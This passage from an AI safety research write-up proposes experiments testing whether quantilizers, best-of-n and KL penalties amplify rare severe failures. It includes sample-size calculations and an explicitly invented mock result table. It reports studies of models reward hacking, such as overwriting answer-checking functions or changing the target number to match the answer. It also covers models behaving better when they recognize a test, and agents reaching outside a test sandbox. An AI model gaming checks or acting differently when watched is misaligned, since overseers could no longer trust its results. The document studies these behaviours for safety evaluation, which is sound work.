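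Neither these two papers nor the earlier experiments by Carey and by Khalaf and colleagues compare the tail outcomes of a quantilizer, best-of-n, KL-penalized training and unregularized training at the same KL divergence. Anyone planning the four experiments below should first search for newer work, especially on long tasks and imperfect imitators.

### How many episodes a comparison needs

Suppose a base policy fails in 1 of 1,000 episodes and the tester wants to notice if optimization doubles that. The usual formula for the number of episodes per arm (an arm is one of the policies in the comparison) is

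$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With $p_1 = 0.001$ and $p_2 = 0.002$, the required sample is $7.85 \times 0.002995 / 0.000001$, or about 23,500 episodes per arm. The two arms would contain about 24 and 47 failures.

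| True amplification of a 1-in-1,000 rate | Episodes per arm | Expected base failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 78,400 | 78 |
| 2 | 23,500 | 24 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 8 |
| 5 | 2,900 | 3 |

The last two rows are approximate because the formula is unreliable when an arm has only a few failures. Testers should analyse such data with an exact test. The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure, so detecting a doubling from 1 in 100,000 takes about 2.35 million episodes per arm.

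Most real designs need more episodes than the formula gives. Comparing every pair among four arms takes six comparisons, and dividing the 5% significance level among them raises the required number of episodes from 23,500 to about 36,300. Repeating prompts also raises it. With ten episodes per prompt and a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes on the same prompt, the tester needs 1.9 times the original 23,500 episodes, or about 44,700.

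Policies also differ from one training run to the next, and extra episodes from one run do not show what a policy would learn in another. Lyu and colleagues did 21 runs with planted answers and hard problems, and only 12 of them led to exploitation. If one run in five produces a dangerous habit, an experiment needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A small experiment can easily miss a real increase in failures, so a non-significant difference is not evidence of safety. To claim that optimization less than doubles the failure rate, a tester needs an upper confidence limit below 2 on the amplification factor, the ratio of the optimized policy's failure rate to the baseline's. If both policies fail in 1 of every 1,000 episodes, about 25,700 episodes per policy give an 80% chance that the one-sided 95% limit falls below 2.

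### Design 1: four methods at equal KL and at equal reward

The hypothesis is that, for the same average true reward, severe failures are rarest under a quantilizer or best-of-n, more common under KL-penalized training, and most common under training with no penalty.

A language model writes a trading plan for one simulated day, and a market simulator carries it out. Using a single plan avoids the compounding that occurs in long tasks. The proxy reward is a small learned model's prediction of the day's profit. The true reward is the simulated profit minus the money that other traders lose, with no lower limit. A severe failure is any plan that moves a share price by more than 5% within a minute. The designer adjusts the base policy's fine-tuning data until about one plan in 1,000 fails.

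There are five arms:

- the base policy
- a quantilizer
- best-of-n
- reinforcement learning with a KL penalty
- reinforcement learning without a penalty, stopped early

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected average reward like early stopping did. The last two arms test whether the same holds for severe failures.

Equal KL and equal reward require separate comparisons, because methods matched on one will rarely match on the other. For equal KL, the designer runs every method at 1 nat and at 3 nats, which means $q = 0.37$ and $n = 6$ at the weaker setting, and $q = 0.05$ and $n = 53$ at the stronger one. For the trained arms, the designer saves the policy at regular intervals and picks the version whose measured KL is closest to the target. All methods should be matched on measured KL, since formulas for selection methods often give only an upper bound. *Best-of-N through the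 Smoothing Lens* (2025) plots the true KL of one such method against its theoretical bound at $N$ of 10, 100 and 500, and a designer can make the same plot for the base policy in use.

To compare methods at equal true reward, the designer runs each one at about six optimization strengths and plots its failure rate against its average true reward. The strengths should include the one that maximizes average true reward, because practitioners will often choose it. HedgeTune, the tuning method of Khalaf and colleagues, finds that strength from the proxy and true scores of a set of responses, without access to the language model's probabilities.

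Some methods may never reach the chosen reward. Tetteh and Fleming tightened several kinds of safety constraint on one navigation task, and reward collapsed towards zero before the worst episodes came within the limit. But on two simulated walking tasks, several methods met the limit and kept their reward. A policy can look safe because it has stopped doing the task, so the comparison has to hold reward fixed.

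With six pairwise comparisons, each arm needs about 36,300 plans. Best-of-53 therefore needs 1.9 million base plans, which the quantilizer can reuse. The main result is an exceedance curve with a confidence band for each arm. At this sample size, each point on the curve is based on at least ten observations down to a probability of about 1 in 3,600. Below 1 in 12,000, the tester can report only an upper limit.

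*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares whole curves during training, by adding a constraint on the full distribution of costs to KL-regularized training. This method could be a sixth arm, but its unweighted constraint should not serve as the pass rule. The constraint adds up how much lower the new policy's cost is than the reference policy's at each quantile and ignores the quantiles where it is higher. Suppose a new policy lowers the cost by 0.1 on all but the worst 0.01% of outputs and raises it by 10,000 on those. It gets almost full credit for the reduction although its average cost has risen by 0.9. The paper also offers a version that puts more weight on the highest costs.

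The result would count against mild optimization if, at equal average true reward, the quantilizer and best-of-n produced severe failures about as often as unpenalized training. It would count against the KL penalty in particular if KL-penalized training produced them about as often as unpenalized training at equal KL.

### Design 2: a planted failure with an adjustable bonus

Natural failures have unknown base rates and rewards, so nobody can compare their amplification with a precise prediction. Planting a failure lets the designer set both. The designer fine-tunes the base model to include a harmless marker action, such as an order to a named dummy account, in a known share of outputs chosen at random. The proxy reward adds a bonus $b$ to every output with the marker, and the true reward subtracts a fixed amount. The marker action is the failure, so a program can detect it without a judge.

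Random planting gives marked outputs the same score distribution as ordinary ones, apart from the bonus $b$, so the KL-regularized optimum multiplies the odds of failure by exactly $e^{b/\beta}$. The table gives the predicted failure rates for a base rate of 1 in 1,000 when ordinary scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Bonus | Quantilizer, $q = 0.1$ | Best-of-10 | KL-regularized optimum, $\beta = 0.5$ |
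|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.76% | 0.67% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 96% |
| Ceiling for any bonus | 1.0% | 1.0% | None, unless the reward has a maximum |

An exact quantilizer cannot exceed its 1% ceiling, so a higher measured rate would mean the code has a bug. The informative arms are a network trained to imitate the top tenth of outputs, as Carey's was, and networks trained by reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty. The hypothesis is that the imitating network's failure rate stays below 1% and the KL-penalized network's stays near the rate given by the formula.

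There is reason to doubt the second half of that hypothesis. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted certain wrong answers. The network has only 100 possible answers per problem, so they could calculate every probability exactly. At the KL-regularized optimum, wrong answers make up the same share of accepted answers as in the base model, 12.8% on average. In ordinary training, which had no KL penalty, the share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share rose to 16%, although one of the ten runs produced much of that increase. Tripling the learning rate made the share rise in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average.

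Li and colleagues attribute the difference to shared parameters. Each problem that accepts a wrong answer makes the network more likely to give that answer on all problems, and each problem that rejects it makes the network less likely to. A designer should therefore run one version of the experiment with the bonus on every prompt and another with the bonus on a tenth of them, and should report the learning rate.

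Training must also have a realistic chance of finding the planted failure. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where honest answers rarely earn a reward and an accepted fake gets about 2.6 times the learning signal it gets on easy ones. Exploitation also required an exposure of at least 1.92 rewarded fakes per training step of 256 responses. A failure with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 starts at no more than 0.26 rewarded fakes per step. The delay before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so such a failure might take over 2,000 steps to be exploited, and they ran only 300. If a short run doesn't amplify a rare failure, that is therefore weak evidence that longer training wouldn't.

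Two control conditions make a null result interpretable. In the first, the bonus is zero, and the planted failure should stay near its base rate. In the second, the reward is so easy to exploit that the policy must learn to do so during training. For this second control, Lyu and colleagues used a judge that accepted every answer in the wrong format, and the model was exploiting it by step 150.

Estimating a base rate of 1 in 1,000 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 base outputs. For a trained policy, 800 outputs are enough to distinguish a rate of 2% from the 1% ceiling with 80% power, so most of the compute goes to training. At a base rate of 1 in 100, testing two reinforcement learning arms with three bonuses and 14 runs per combination takes 84 runs. Lyu and colleagues averaged 4.8 GPU hours per main run, so these would take about 400 GPU hours. Repeating only the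 largest bonus at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, with the longer training, would add about 1,000 GPU hours.

The tester plots the measured failure rate of every run against the predicted rate. Mild optimization fails this test if the imitating network's failure rate exceeds its ceiling in several runs, or if the KL-penalized networks fail far more often than the formula predicts for their $\beta$.

### Design 3: long tasks and late harm

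The third design varies the length of the task and whether the limit applies to each step or to the whole episode. The hypothesis is that the failure rate climbs with task length under a per-step limit but stays roughly level under a per-episode limit.

Five arms run at lengths of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps: the base policy, a KL limit of 0.01 nats per step, a KL limit of 1 nat per episode, a quantilizer with $q = 0.99$ at every step, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.37$ that ranks whole simulated plans. The designer tunes the environment so that the base policy fails in 1 of 1,000 episodes at every length. The worst failure rates that the KL limits allow are then:

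| Steps | Limit of 0.01 nats per step | Limit of 1 nat per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 22% |
| 100 | 22% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 22% |

The two limits allow the same total at 100 steps, so a large gap there would point to a fault in the implementation. Cohen and colleagues enforced the episode limit with a network that takes the KL budget as an input and whose architecture keeps the divergence within it. They raised the budget gradually during training. Their theory uses the largest divergence over all possible observations instead of the average. A tester can approximate this by summing the step divergences in each episode and reporting the highest total alongside the average.

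The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) could supply multi-step tasks in which language models use tools. In its comparison of two related DeepSeek models on identical tasks, reinforcement learning was associated with substantially more reward hacking. The designer would have to extend the tasks to 1,000 steps and add a base policy with a known failure rate.

Half of the possible failures should cause harm only after the agent stops, for example when the simulator settles a borrowed position 50 steps later. A failure is any loss to others above a threshold fixed in advance. The tester grades every episode twice, once when the agent stops and again after settlement.

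With 2,900 episodes per arm at each length, the tester can detect a fivefold rise in an arm's failure rate between 10 steps and 1,000. At 1,000 steps that takes 2.9 million actions per arm, compared with 23.5 million to detect a doubling. If the arms with an episode limit fail five times as often at 1,000 steps as at 10, the main remedy for long tasks has not worked. If the second grading adds many more failures in the optimized arms than in the base policy, that would also count against mild optimization, because optimization would have moved harm past the end of the episode.

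### Design 4: an imperfect imitator in unfamiliar situations

An AI that imitates people is hard to test in new situations because nobody knows what those people would have done. A scripted demonstrator avoids this problem. The designer writes a trading program that never places certain orders, so its failure rate is zero by construction. The designer can then run the program in any situation, including those left out of the imitator's training data.

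A language model learns to imitate 10,000 of the program's episodes. The designer then tests it in familiar conditions and in three situations absent from the data: a trading halt, a new type of order, and an instruction that contradicts an earlier one. An order counts as a failure if it is on a list of severe orders and the program would never place it. Based on the theory of Cohen and colleagues, the hypothesis is that optimization amplifies the imitator's failures more in the unfamiliar situations than in the familiar ones, at the same KL divergence from the imitator.

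The experiment would compare the demonstrator, the imitator, a 0.37-quantilizer of the imitator, a policy trained within 1 nat of the imitator, and a cautious version of the imitator. The cautious version applies the ask-for-help rule of Cohen and colleagues to five imitators trained on different parts of the data. These five models only approximate the imitator in their theory, so the result would not settle whether the ideal version works.

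The experiment should include a sixth arm that is expected to fail. Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting the *total variation distance*, which adds up the absolute differences between two policies' probabilities, is a poor safeguard. Under this limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize reward, even if the base policy imitates the trusted person perfectly. The sixth arm could follow the imitator in 99% of episodes and an unrestricted maximizer in the other 1%, which keeps it very close to the imitator by this measure. If the test misses this arm's failures, it is too weak to show that the other arms are safe.

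Detecting a difference in amplification takes more data than detecting amplification. Suppose the imitator fails in 1 of 1,000 episodes everywhere, and optimization doubles the rate in familiar situations and quadruples it in unfamiliar ones. Showing that the rate grows by a larger factor in unfamiliar situations takes about 45,000 episodes for each policy in each kind of situation.

For every situation, the tester reports how the optimized policy compares with the imitator and with the demonstrator. The result counts against mild optimization if the optimized policies exceed the failure limit in the unfamiliar situations while their KL divergence and their behaviour in familiar situations look acceptable.

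### A reporting template, filled in with a mock result

The table below is a one-page template with invented numbers from Design 1. The tester decided beforehand that a severe failure is a plan that makes others lose at least 1,000 points. Passing required the upper 95% limit on the rate of severe failures to be below 1 in 10,000.

| Item to report | Base policy | KL-penalized policy |
|---|---|---|
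| KL from the base policy, whole output | 0 | 3.0 nats |
| Episodes and training runs | 40,000, one model | 40,000, from 16 runs |
| Planted test failures that the judge caught | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Average true reward | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Episodes costing 10 or more | 40 | 120 |
| Episodes costing 100 or more | 4 | 40 |
| Episodes costing 1,000 or more | 0 | 6 |
| Upper 95% limit on the severe failure rate | 0.75 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
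| CVaR, worst 0.1% of episodes | 19 | 235 |
| Severe failures in the worst training run | Not applicable | 5 in 2,500 episodes |
| Highest severe failure rate that the KL allows | Not applicable | 39% |
| Situations not covered | Trading halts | Trading halts |
| Verdict on average reward | Reference | Pass |
| Verdict on severe failures | Pass | Fail |

The optimized policy's average reward is 0.25 higher than the base policy's (95% interval 0.13 to 0.37), even with the losses from all 120 harmful episodes included. But harmful episodes are three times as common under the optimized policy, and episodes that lose at least 100 points are ten times as common. The tenfold ratio is based on four such episodes under the base policy, so its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 40.

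The measured rate of severe failures is far below the 39% that the KL divergence allows, but that limit is so high that staying under it is not reassuring. At the measured rate, a million uses would produce about 150 severe failures.

Five of the six severe failures came from the same training run, which had a severe failure rate of 1 in 500. The upper limit of 3 in 10,000 assumes that episodes are independent, so it is too low for a developer who might deploy the policy from that run. The developer should read that run's transcripts before choosing a policy from any of the other 15 runs, since those policies may show the same behavior in a weaker form.

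### When a planted failure is a poor stand-in

The most serious objection to these designs is that planted failures may not behave like natural ones. Lyu and colleagues state that their planting does not model how such answers emerge spontaneously. In their main runs, they replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples with planted ones. Without planting, only 19 of 174,760 responses from their base model were of any of the 14 kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, also say it is an open question whether their method works on failures that arise naturally.

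*Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of models that learn to cheat on programming tasks, suggests that planting a failure in fine-tuning data can change its form as well as its frequency. A 7-billion-parameter model that had seen cheating in its fine-tuning data always cheated by overwriting the function that checks its answer. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone instead changed the target number to match its answer. The models also differ in size, which may explain part of the difference. Whatever the cause, a detector built to catch overwritten checking functions would miss a changed target number.

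Planted failures are a sound way to test whether a bound holds. If a trained quantilizer takes a marker action more often than its ceiling allows, the ceiling is unreliable for that training method, regardless of what natural failures look like. Planted failures are much weaker evidence of how often real failures will occur, because the designer chose both the base rate and the bonus. Testers should therefore use them to check bounds and detectors, and sample the base policy separately for natural failures.

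The designer can also make the planted failures more realistic by using several kinds that differ in length, in how many prompts trigger them and in how the proxy scores them, and by matching those features to any natural failures found in sampling. The tester should check for them throughout training, because the policy may switch from one to another. In three of six runs where Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, the other pattern had replaced the one that training exploited first by the end.

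### Cost, safe simulation and models that recognize a test

The whole study by Lyu and colleagues took about 242 GPU hours, so a university group could run a small version of Design 2. Larger models take much more compute. Importance sampling can reduce the number of episodes needed, although Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers to a prompt. A pilot of Design 1 could use Carey's three public environments and would take little compute. It could start with Video Pinball, the only one to which the quantilizer theorem applies.

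A realistic simulation can itself be dangerous if the agent can reach anything outside it, as the agents in AISI's cybersecurity test did. The simulator should have no network connection, and the severe action should be a harmless stand-in. Schwarzer and Niekum used a game about a secret password instead of requests for hazardous information, partly because repeating tests with such requests would have meant releasing material that others could misuse. These precautions make a test less realistic. A model may treat a dummy account differently from a real one, so a tester can report only that the policy took the stand-in action, and has to argue separately that it would take the real one.

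Capable models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave better than they would in use. If this suppresses half of the failures under both policies, both measured failure rates are half their true values, but the amplification factor is still correct. If optimization makes the model better at recognizing tests, the measured factor is too low. For example, if the base policy recognizes half of the tests, the optimized policy recognizes 90%, and neither fails in tests it recognizes, the measured amplification is a fifth of the true value.

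A tester can estimate how much test awareness differs between arms by having a judge mark the episodes in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test, then comparing the share marked in each arm. A model can notice a test without mentioning it, though. Small models trained from scratch on an artificial task, like the multiplication network of Li and colleagues, have no concept of a test, so running Design 2 on one first checks the arithmetic without this complication. For larger models, the tester can feed in recorded inputs from real use, with the tools disconnected, and compare the failure rates with those in the simulator. If the optimized policy fails more often on the recorded inputs than in the simulator and the base policy does not, the amplification factor from the simulator is too low.
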